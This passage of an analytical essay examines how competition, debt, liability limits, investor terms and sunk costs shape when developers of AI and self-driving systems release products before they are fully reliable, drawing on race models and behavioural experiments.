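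Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, tried to answer him. They compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) explains that they ran 500 scenarios, varying how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve and how much Americans drive. Releasing earlier saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios, and in the long term in every scenario. In the worst case, waiting for much safer cars led to over half a million more deaths.

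In the first of two paired scenarios, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust these cars more and adopt them a decade faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

The conclusion follows largely from the assumption that the cars are already safer than people on the day they go on sale. In the release model, the relevant harm is the car's failure rate minus the human one, which is then negative from the start. Every mile a car takes over from a human saves lives on average, so delay loses both lives and money, and there is no trade-off between them. Kalra and Groves add an estimate of how large the loss might be, and they show that faster adoption later doesn't make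 up for it under the conditions they tried.

Their other important assumption is that cars improve mainly by being on the road in large numbers. They found that waiting could lead to about as many deaths as releasing sooner if cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, but they thought this implausible. The simulation could not test it, because the pace of improvement is an input. Kalra and Groves's *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* explains that the user sets the pace of improvement and adoption, and the model calculates the resulting deaths.

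Waymo's record since then suggests that the condition was less implausible than it looked. Its 95% reduction in serious crashes exceeds the study's strictest standard, and Waymo achieved it in less than 0.01% of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. But deaths may not have fallen as far as serious crashes. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that it would take a billion miles to know. Human drivers average only about eleven deaths over that distance.

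RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of the robotics start-up Nuro, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the study. Kalra's own conclusion was milder than the simulation results implied. She said that a crash by even a fairly safe car might set off a backlash that stopped the whole industry, so the right standard probably lies somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

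These models don't cover a car that is still worse than a human driver. Suppose a fleet of constant size starts out ten times as deadly as human drivers, and experience on the road cuts its death rate tenfold every year. The fleet kills more people than it saves in the first year, and the lives it saves later don't offset those deaths until about 4.3 years after release. If it starts out a thousand times as deadly, that takes 434 years. The open-source driving system that Liu and colleagues tested had a crash rate roughly a thousand times that of human drivers. Starting with a few cars and adding more as they improve would greatly reduce the early deaths, which again supports running pilots.

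Even the 4.3-year figure depends on the assumption that the car could not have improved without public use. If a year in the laboratory would have brought the same tenfold improvement, a company that waited would have had an identical car without the early deaths. So a developer whose system is below the human standard can't justify releasing it by citing *The Enemy of Good*. It has to show that it will learn something from deployment that it could not learn more safely.

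Passing the human standard does not fully settle whether a developer should release. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats a reduction in total harm as a starting point. A car that kills fewer people than human drivers do may kill different people, such as pedestrians who never agreed to the trial. Many AI products also have no equivalent of the dangerous human driver to replace. For example, a hospital that already has good radiologists loses less by waiting for Osier's software than a hospital that has none.

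### How rivals raise the cost of waiting

A rival can make delay far more expensive than salaries and computing bills do. Suppose the first developer to release wins a market worth $1.5 billion and the other gets nothing. If there is a 3% chance each month that the rival releases first, then a month's delay puts about $45 million at risk. Added to the $5 million in the worked example, that raises the waiting cost tenfold, and the developer releases a year earlier with one nine fewer. (This is an approximation, because the chance that the prize has already gone grows with time.)

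If the runner-up can still earn $1.35 billion, the same rival adds only $4.5 million a month to the cost of waiting, and the best delay is about 20 months. The race then lowers the reliability customers get by a third of a nine instead of a whole nine. How much the runner-up can earn therefore matters as much as how close the rival is.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the best-known model of an AI race around this loss. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the teams'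 enmity.

Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, which is worth *e* times the safety level. It also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, these effects balance when everyone chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

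| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes teams more likely to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a clear reason to do so, while a team that knows neither its own strength nor its rivals' can only respond to the average case. Frontier labs publish benchmark scores and watch each other's launches, so their situation is closer to the right-hand column than to the left.

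All the danger in this model comes from how much teams mind losing. If *e* is 0, meaning that a team doesn't mind who succeeds, every team chooses full safety. The same happens in the left-hand column if *µ* is at least *en*, because skill then matters so much that skimping on safety gains little ground. No team in the model is short of money, so rivalry alone can produce unsafe releases, and a hurried launch need not be a sign of financial strain.

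*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the amount of harm at stake doesn't restrain racing developers when the harm would fall on everyone alike. To illustrate with Tan's formulas and invented numbers, suppose two players can each pay $10 billion to deploy a system that has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $1 trillion if it isn't. Each player's expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 billion, so a player that took everything into account would deploy only for a prize above $122 billion.

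But a player that expects its rival to deploy will face that $100 billion whether it goes first or second, so the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. It weighs a 90% chance of the prize against the $10 billion cost of deploying, and deploys for any prize above $11 billion. Tan calls the range between $11 billion and $122 billion the "suicide region" because the players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Doubling the size of the catastrophe raises the upper figure to $233 billion and leaves the lower one unchanged. In the terms of the release model, the players act as though *s* were zero.

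The width of that region depends on how much of the prize goes to the winner. In this example, the region disappears if the runner-up gets about 48% of the prize, and with an equal split nobody has a reason to go first. Tan also shows that the region would disappear if a player that deployed an unsafe system faced a penalty of twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. That penalty would be $2 trillion here, more than any company could post as a deposit, but smaller penalties would narrow the region.

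Another of his results holds even if the players share the prize. A player that thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 85% believes that going first reduces the expected damage to itself by $50 billion. This exceeds the cost of deploying, so the player would go first even if the prize were worthless. Developers who sincerely believe they are more careful than their rivals can therefore race hardest, and their reason to race grows with the danger they see.

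The argument's weak point is its assumption that the rival is about to deploy an equally or more dangerous system whatever the first player does. If the rival would also hold back, waiting avoids the catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first, but argues that it describes players who have not yet started to race. He accepts that a leader able to verify that its rival is far behind would go back to weighing the full harm. The claim that the catastrophe's size cancels out therefore fits the last weeks of a close race better than the years before it.

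Rivals can also shorten a useful delay. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab whose new AI can find security flaws for both defenders, who want to patch them, and attackers, who want to exploit them. Releasing it to both at once makes attacks more frequent and leaves defenders little better off. Giving it to defenders first lets them patch before the attackers catch up. The lab chooses the length of this head start by weighing the protection it gives against a fixed cost for each week of delay.

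For the move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start in the model was 24 weeks. The lab lost 1.2 units from the delay, and defenders avoided about 3.5 units of damage, where one unit is the damage an attack on wholly unpatched systems does in a week. The best head start shrinks in steps as the lab's loss from delay grows. The model contains no competing labs and doesn't need a winner-takes-all prize, but a competitor's effect would be included in the loss from delay. The 24-week figure deserves little weight because Landolt and colleagues chose the size of that loss from a range where the decision was interesting, and because a panel of simulated experts, all played by a language model, estimated what each AI model could do.

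Competition can instead encourage safety when customers care about it and the market isn't winner-take-all. In Tsoy (2026), *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, one company supplies a model to several businesses, such as travel agencies that run it as a chatbot. Accidents cost the agencies money, so an agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes customers from the others. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the agencies' joint profits. With five agencies selling moderately similar services, Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in costs is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the industry as a whole.

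The supplier has a weaker incentive to invest in safety, and may invest too little, because its work benefits every agency but its fees recover only part of that benefit. Competition also lowers the agencies' profits, and in some markets that reduces total spending on safety even though each agency is trying to outdo the rest.

Tsoy's result depends on there being no winner-takes-all prize, meaning that no agency can use the AI to drive the others out of business. He also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that agencies face fines or lose reputation when accidents happen. That assumption probably holds for a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice, at least when the customer finds out. The model covers how much agencies spend on safety but not when they release, so an agency could outspend its rivals on safety and still launch too soon.

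## Models of how debt, deadlines and sunk capital change the choice

The release model treated the developer as one person spending their own money. In practice, lenders, shareholders and injured bystanders share the gains and losses unequally, and how these are divided can change the release date even when the product and competitors stay the same.

### Debt and the temptation to gamble

Suppose a developer owes its lenders $1 billion next year and owns nothing but its product. If it waits and finishes testing, the product will be sound and worth $0.9 billion. If it ships now, the product will turn out to be worth either $1.6 billion or nothing, with equal odds. (These figures are invented, like those in the later examples.)

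| $ billion | Wait | Ship, and it works | Ship, and it fails | Ship, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders get | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Owners get | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

Waiting is worth more in total, but all of that value would go to the lenders. The owners expect $0.3 billion from shipping, so they ship. Shipping costs the lenders $0.4 billion on average, of which $0.3 billion goes to the owners and $0.1 billion is lost to both.

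Economists call this *risk-shifting*. In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) compare it to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a small stake of their own. They conclude that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner had put in $10,000.

In this example the owners prefer to ship at any debt above $0.2 billion, even if the company could repay it in full by waiting. With $0.5 billion of debt, waiting would leave the owners $0.4 billion after repaying the lenders, but shipping would give them $0.55 billion on average, because the lenders would absorb the loss if the product failed. A rich parent company that had guaranteed the whole $1 billion would wait. It would have to repay the lenders in every case, so it would expect to lose $0.1 billion by waiting and $0.2 billion by shipping.

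Lenders can anticipate this. Ignoring interest, they would pay $0.9 billion for the developer's promise to repay $1 billion if they were sure it would wait, but only $0.5 billion if they expected it to ship. The owners therefore bear the lost $0.1 billion when they borrow, which gives them a reason to accept a *covenant*, a loan condition that restricts what they can do later. In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, Myers (1976) compares accepting a covenant to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens.

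Jensen and Meckling think covenants could fully protect lenders only if they were so detailed that the lenders would practically be running the company. A condition on release is easier to write than most because a tester can measure a failure rate, but measuring very low failure rates gets expensive.

The lenders could also offer a deal later. If the developer waited, the lenders would gain $0.4 billion and the owners would lose $0.3 billion, so a deal could benefit both. The lenders could, for example, reduce the debt to $0.55 billion, which would leave the owners $0.35 billion if they waited. But if the reduction came without conditions, the owners would still ship, because shipping would bring them an average of $0.525 billion. The lenders therefore have to make the reduction depend on waiting, and be able to check that the developer has waited.

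So the lenders in this example are the ones who want a delay. They pressure the developer to ship sooner if the loan falls due before the product is ready and they refuse to extend it.

Debt can also stop owners from paying for improvements, a problem now known as *debt overhang*. Suppose a product is worth $0.8 billion, and another $100 million of engineering and testing would raise that to $1.05 billion. The work is worth doing, but if the company owes $1 billion, owners who put in the $100 million get back only $50 million, while the lenders gain $200 million. In Myers's model, owners pay for such work only if the finished product is worth more than the outlay and the debt together, here $1.1 billion. He applies this to research, training and maintenance as well as to new projects, so it should cover safety testing too.

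Debt overhang reduces spending on closing the last reliability gap, but it hastens release only if somebody will buy the unfinished product. Otherwise the lenders take over the company or close it. Myers considers short loans as a remedy, because a loan that matures before the owners decide whether to invest doesn't distort the decision. For a developer whose timetable may slip, though, each renewal date is another deadline. According to his theory, companies should borrow little if their value depends mostly on future spending, as it does for most AI developers before release.

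### Harm the company cannot pay for

In the first example, suppose a failed launch also does $2 billion of harm to the public. Shipping is then worth minus $0.2 billion to society, compared with $0.9 billion for waiting. The owners still expect $0.3 billion from shipping, because limited liability protects their other property and the victims can sue only a company that has nothing left.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that the problem arises even without debt. In his model a company takes care at a cost of *x*, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident does harm *ℓ*, the level of care that is best for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*ℓ*. But a company with assets *y* can't lose more than *y*. If *y* is smaller than *ℓ* and the company cares only about its average result, it minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. It therefore takes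 too little care, and if it has few enough assets it takes none.

For example, suppose a developer has $200 million in assets and a product that could cause an accident doing $10 billion of harm. Three more months of testing would cost $15 million and cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. That would reduce the expected harm to the public by $100 million but the developer's own expected loss by only $2 million, so the developer ships. The testing would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $1.5 billion in assets. In the release model, *s* is 1/50, so the developer would release at a failure rate 50 times as high as it would if it bore all the harm.

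This effect gets stronger as a company runs out of money. Osier has $24 million today and will have $6 million in nine months, so the most a lawsuit can take from it shrinks every month. Its managers may still care about their patients or their careers, but the threat of damages deters them less and less.

A different liability rule can make testing worthwhile for more developers. The calculation above assumes *strict liability*, under which the developer pays for any accident it causes. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took too little care. If courts treat the three months of testing as the required standard, a developer that does the testing owes nothing, while one that skips it has a 2% chance of losing its assets. Testing then pays for itself once a developer has $750 million in assets, half the amount needed under strict liability, so the developer with $200 million still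 ships without testing.

The law could instead require full insurance. An insurer that could see the developer's testing would charge about $200 million without the extra three months of testing and $100 million with them, so the developer would do the testing. But if the insurer can't tell the difference, it charges the same either way, and the developer has even less reason to test than when its own $200 million was at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) draws the same distinction, and warns that such requirements can also keep companies with few assets out of activities they should be able to take up. A developer that can't afford the premium closes or never starts, instead of shipping early.

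### Bills that come due either way

An enormous computing bill gives a developer no extra reason to ship if the company can pay it in every outcome. Suppose waiting is worth *A*, shipping is worth *B* and the bill is *F*. The bill reduces the value of both options by the same amount, so *A* − *F* is greater than *B* − *F* exactly when *A* is greater than *B*.

That changes if Osier might be unable to pay. The data centre is then a creditor, and its contract tempts the owners to gamble just as a bank loan would. The contract may cause Osier to run out of money before its engineers finish. If that happens, shutting down leaves the owners with nothing, so they will prefer any launch that has some chance of success. Osier will ship if some hospitals will buy software that reads 99% of scans correctly, but if they all insist on proof of 99.9%, it has nothing to sell and shuts down.

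A fixed obligation that leaves capacity idle before release can also push a company in no danger to release sooner. Suppose Osier needs the reserved computers only to serve customers. Without the contract, it would rent computers for $0.5 million a month after release, so it would keep only $0.5 million of its $1 million monthly revenue. With the contract, it pays for the computers whether or not it has released, so release brings in the full $1 million. The contract therefore raises Osier's waiting cost from $2 million a month to $2.5 million. In the release model, the failure rate at release is proportional to the waiting cost, so Osier would release with a failure rate a quarter higher.

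The effect is modest, about a tenth of a nine. It disappears if Osier can use the computers for testing in the meantime or rent them out at cost. It is easy to exaggerate the effect by counting the idle computers twice, once as a bill and again as lost revenue.

### Investors who can stop paying

A company doesn't have to repay its shareholders by a set date, but they can refuse to put in more money. Many start-ups receive their funding in stages, with each payment depending on a milestone. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why investors might want this arrangement. Investors can't fully observe how well the company is doing, so they commit to ending the funding if its results are poor, which discourages managers from misusing the money.

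The threat works only if investors would sometimes carry it out, which can close a good company. In an earlier version, *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, investors may stop funding the company after a bad period even though everybody knows that each period's production is worth funding. A rival can take advantage of this by making the company's results bad enough for the investors to leave, without having to convince anyone that the market is unprofitable. Easier terms would give the rival less reason to try, but they would also weaken the investors' hold over the managers, so the best contract balances the two effects.

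How staged funding affects release depends on the milestone. Suppose Osier will get another $30 million if it signs its first paying hospital by month nine. If the software isn't ready by then, its managers have a strong reason to ship anyway. A rival can also cut its price and cause Osier to miss the target even with good software.

If the milestone is instead a clean run of 3,000 scans, shipping early doesn't help, and failing the test means closure. Managers can still cheat by repeating the test. Software that misreads one scan in 1,000 on average has only a 5% chance of a clean run on a single attempt, but a better than even chance of at least one in fourteen attempts, so the investors need to know about every attempt.

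Investors may also be unable to carry out a threat to stop funding. Suppose a backer spends $1 billion on a system and then learns that finishing it will take another $1 billion, after which it will be worth $1.3 billion. The backer would not have started if it had known this, because the project loses $0.7 billion overall. But the first billion is already spent, and the second earns a profit of $0.3 billion, so the backer pays. It is right to ignore what it has already spent, so this is not the sunk cost fallacy.

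Economists say such a developer has a *soft budget constraint*. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, argue that this encourages people to start slow projects because they expect a rescue. Having many small lenders can prevent this. If the first lender has no money left, a second one must supply the next billion in exchange for part of the return. The first lender then has less reason to supervise the project closely, so the finished system is worth less, say $0.9 billion. At that value nobody will pay for the second stage, so people with slow projects don't start them. But this also deters slow projects that would have been very profitable.

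In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, nobody can sell an unfinished system. If they could, an entrepreneur whose funding ended would have a reason to ship whatever customers would accept, and would close only if they accepted nothing. A soft budget removes that pressure, so it has much the same effect as patient capital. But it also keeps some projects going that should have stopped, and it requires a backer with spare cash. A large investor that has committed all its money elsewhere may be no better able to pay for a delay than a small one.

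The terms on which a company employs its managers also matter. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) finds that the best way to encourage innovation is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to pay for long-term success. In practice, this could mean job security, generous severance terms and stock options that managers can't exercise for years. Manso studied how people discover better methods rather than safety, but similar reasoning applies to release decisions.

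Suppose a manager will lose her job if she misses the launch date. If she ships on time, there is a 20% chance of an accident, and she would lose her job for that too. She ships because that gives her an 80% chance of keeping her job, while waiting gives her none. If the board promises not to fire her for a delay, waiting becomes the safer choice for her. But if it also promises not to fire her for an accident, she no longer has a personal reason to wait. Protecting managers' jobs also doesn't give the company more money, so it can still run out before finishing the reliability work.

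### Why sunk capital can keep a promise

A large investment can also make a developer more careful, because the developer has more to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company would keep a promise about quality that no court could enforce, if its managers placed no value on honesty. In their model, customers can't judge quality before they buy, but if the company cheats any customer, all of them find out and never trust it again.

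Such a company keeps its promise only if being trusted is profitable. Suppose trust earns it a premium of *π* a year, its investors discount future income at a rate of *r* a year, and breaking the promise would bring a single gain of *G*. An income of *π* a year forever is worth *π*/*r* today, so the company keeps its promise if

*π*/*r* > *G*

A hypothetical developer has promised to finish its safety tests before release. Customers' trust is worth $200 million a year to it, and skipping the tests would bring in an extra $1 billion once. At a discount rate of 10%, the trust is worth $2 billion today, so the developer keeps its promise. At 30%, the trust is worth only $667 million, so the developer skips the tests. The trust and the one-time gain are worth the same at 20%.

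Most of the difference comes from the years after the fifth, which impatient investors value much less. The first five years of trust are worth $758 million at 10% and $487 million at 30%, while all the later years together are worth $1,242 million at 10% and $180 million at 30%.

Impatience also directly raises the cost of waiting. Postponing a $1 billion payoff by a year costs $91 million at a 10% discount rate and $231 million at 30%. Patient investors therefore lose less by waiting, and they lose more if an early release destroys customers' trust. But patience doesn't prevent risk-shifting. The owners in the first example would ship even at a discount rate of zero, because they gamble with the lenders' money.

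A short runway can make patient investors act like impatient ones. If a company has a 15% chance each year of running out of money, its owners should add roughly that much to their discount rate, because the company may fail before they collect the premium. A 10% rate becomes about 25%, at which point breaking the promise in the example is worth more than keeping it. Growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler note that a growing company needs a smaller premium to stay honest. If the $200 million grew by 15% a year, its present value would be $1.33 billion even at a 30% discount rate, so keeping the promise would still be worth more if the gain from breaking it stayed at $1 billion.

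Klein and Leffler use sunk capital to explain why competition doesn't eliminate the premium. In their account, companies compete by spending heavily on things they can't resell, such as an expensive sign or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. The premium then covers a normal return on that spending, which acts as a bond that the company forfeits if it cheats. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a brand or a long safety record. Computers that are easy to resell are a much weaker bond, because a developer that has lost its customers' trust can still sell them.

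In the theory, long supply contracts that are hard to escape also count as part of the bond. Reserving a data centre might therefore make a rich developer's promise more credible, since the developer would have to keep paying after losing its customers. A poor developer with the same contract runs out of money sooner, and its owners can walk away from the remaining payments.

In *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, Maksimovic and Titman (1991) combine the two theories and find that debt can make a company's promise of quality less believable. In the example, suppose $120 million of the yearly $200 million goes to lenders as interest. The owners' remaining $80 million a year is worth $800 million at 10%. If they can pay themselves the $1 billion gain before the company collapses, they now prefer to break the promise. A covenant that stopped them from taking the money out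 would remove the temptation, because the full $1 billion would go to the lenders, who are owed $1.2 billion.

Maksimovic and Titman also find an exception, which is that debt may make a company's promises more believable if its assets would sell for a high price. A plausible reason is that owners without debt could cheat, sell the assets and keep the proceeds, whereas in a company with debt, lenders with first claim on the assets would take that money.

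The bond is weakest where customers have the most trouble seeing the last reliability gap. Klein and Leffler assume that customers always discover cheating. If discovery is uncertain, the developer in the example keeps its promise at a 10% discount rate only if the chance of discovery is above one half. A hospital that reads 1,000 scans a month would expect about one mistake a month from software that is 99.9% reliable, and one every ten months from software that is 99.99% reliable. It might need most of a year to notice that it had the less reliable software. If the people harmed are not customers, their injuries reduce trust in the developer only if customers care about them.

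The promise also fails if everyone knows when the company will end. In its last year it has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and customers who expect this won't pay extra for quality that year. With no premium to lose in the last year, the company also cheats the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present. Klein and Leffler point out that the promise can still hold if customers know the company may close but not when. A developer whose funding publicly ends on a fixed date will therefore find it harder to convince customers than one whose prospects are uncertain.

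Young companies have a further disadvantage because a reputation may take years to become worth protecting. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* concludes that new borrowers can face the worst incentives and are the most likely to need covenants and close monitoring. A start-up racing to its first release may therefore have a lot of sunk capital but little reputation to protect.

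## Experiments on sunk costs and on races

The developers in these models ignore money already spent, unless it has left them with a debt or a reputation, and they cut safety only when they expect to benefit. Real managers may not behave this way. Experimenters have studied whether people continue a project because they have already spent a lot on it, and whether they take more risks when a rival is ahead.

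### Carrying on because of past spending

Psychologists call persistence with a failing project *escalation of commitment*. Barry Staw began the research with his 1976 paper *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. He had 240 business students play an executive who gives $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions, sees how the division does, and then splits another $20 million between them. Half the students made the first choice themselves, and half read that someone else had made it. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other groups gave less than $10 million to the division chosen earlier.

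Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a faster, more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would still have spent the last 10% of the research money. In another version, an employee proposed building such a plane from scratch with the company's last $1 million of research money, and only 10 of 60 students agreed.

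The contrast is not quite fair, because finishing the old project gets a $10 million plane for about $1 million more, while the new proposal gets only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and tried a new proposal costing $10 million. Again 10 of 60 accepted, but that plane also required ten times as much new money. They never offered a $10 million plane for $1 million to anyone who had spent nothing.

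Their best evidence came from a theatre experiment. They randomly charged the first 60 season-ticket buyers the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets each, while both discount groups used 3.3. The effect faded after six months, and the groups didn't differ significantly over the last five plays. The experiment involved real money and real choices, but only 54 people remained in the analysis.

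Later work supports the general effect more than it supports Staw's version. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 98 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence that past spending affects decisions. The effect was stronger among students and young people, who are also the usual subjects of such studies. Its size differed between decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and decisions about putting more money into a project, which are closer to a developer's problem.

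Some studies found no sunk cost effect. Friedman and colleagues had people play a computer treasure hunt, and most players ignored the cost of sailing to an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices, and those who paid more didn't use it more.

Staw's finding about personal responsibility looks less certain. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to replicate it with 365 people and found no escalation. Their participants instead put more money into more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts to repeat Staw's study, lists that failed replication and a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025),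 whose methods were registered in advance, reported partial support.

The sunk-cost effect may extend to effort. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) offered people projects that had a 40% to 60% chance of success and required solving an arithmetic problem. Some projects then turned out to require a second problem. In both experiments, with 36 and 89 participants, people were more willing to solve a problem for a project they had already worked on than for a new one. Selection may explain part of this difference, because people saw a project's second problem only if they had accepted its first.

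### When past spending is a good reason

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that reacting to past spending can be rational, because it often indicates how close a project is to success. Suppose Osier's engineers know that the next nine of reliability will take between one and twelve months, and that each length is equally likely. At the start, the chance of finishing in the coming month is 1 in 12. After eight months without success, it is 1 in 4. A month's pay now buys three times the chance of finishing, so a manager who would have refused to start the work might sensibly continue it.

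The same eight months can also lower the chance of ever finishing. If the engineers had thought at the start that the goal had a 50% chance of being impossible, the chance of finishing would have dropped from 50% to 25%. So an outsider can't tell whether managers who persist are being foolish without knowing what they have learned along the way.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon also cite reputation, since a person known for finishing things may attract partners more easily. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they put more into something they had already invested in. The pattern reversed when there was no earlier investment. An executive who cancels an expensive project may therefore look worse even when cancelling is right.

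### Persistence can mean shipping or waiting

Almost all these experiments measure whether people keep paying. A developer that keeps paying to improve its system is delaying release, not shipping too early. If the result of the plane experiment applied directly to Osier, its managers, having spent $36 million, would spend more on reaching 99.9% and perhaps release later than they should.

Past spending could still lead managers to release software sooner by making them too optimistic. Arkes and Blumer asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those told that $10 million had already gone into it gave an average estimate of 41%, compared with 34% for those considering a new project. Managers with the same bias might believe their software is ready when it isn't. But the bias could also delay release if they believe the next nine is only a month away and decide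 to wait for it.

Past losses could also make managers more willing to gamble. Arkes and Blumer explain their results with *prospect theory*, in which each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. As an illustration, suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its size in millions of dollars. Managers who still feel the $36 million as a loss have a pain of 6. A gamble with even odds of losing another $13 million or winning back $11 million would leave them with a pain of 7 or 5, which averages 6. They would be indifferent to the gamble, even though it loses $1 million on average, while managers who had put the $36 million out of their minds would refuse it. Shipping untested software is a gamble of this sort, and so is spending a company's last cash on another nine of reliability that it may never reach.

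Another explanation is that people like to finish things. Roth and colleagues note that researchers have often failed to separate past spending from closeness to completion. In the plane question, for instance, the project that had already cost a lot was also nearly finished. When Conlon and Garland varied the two separately in 1993, closeness to completion had an effect and past spending didn't.

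In the last reliability gap, the effect of this wish to finish depends on what the developer's managers count as finished. Software that reads 99% of scans correctly can look 99% finished, which makes release seem like the only step left. A manager who counts nines towards a target of 99.9% sees two steps done and one to go. If the company has defined the project as passing a safety test, the wish to finish should push managers towards passing it.

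The evidence lacks an experiment that varies past spending at random and lets people choose between shipping and more testing. The closest is a much older role-playing exercise about a product already on sale. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, J. Scott Armstrong (1977) had groups act as the managers of a company selling a dangerous drug. None of the 57 groups playing the standard version withdrew it, and 79% took active steps to keep it on the market. Of the people who judged that decision in a questionnaire, 97% called it irresponsible.

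This is troubling evidence about what people will do in a corporate role. But Armstrong didn't compare rich companies with poor ones, so the study can't show that a shortage of money made the groups behave worse. Withdrawing a product also differs from launching one, because it means giving up sales the company already has.

In a 2026 article, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester report two experiments in which innovation managers escalated differently in a new project depending on whether their previous mistake had been persisting too long or giving up too soon. A founder who once abandoned a product that then succeeded for a rival may therefore respond to a delay differently from one who spent years on a product that failed.

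### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied the other tendency directly. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Players could see each other's past choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it.

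If both players chose Safe in a round, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Players who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

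These rules imply the following average earnings for the player in the left-hand column in a race of nine rounds, the expected length:

| Player | Rival | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
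| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Nearly all the money is in the prize, and a lead of half a step wins it. Even at the highest risk, a single Unsafe choice is very profitable against a rival who always plays Safe. A player who is behind also risks little by choosing Unsafe, because losers suffer no setbacks. On a simple calculation, players who fall behind should therefore lean towards Unsafe.

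The analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 people. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both 60% and 90% maximum risk, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90%. In a 10% version that the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip bets, did not predict Unsafe play.

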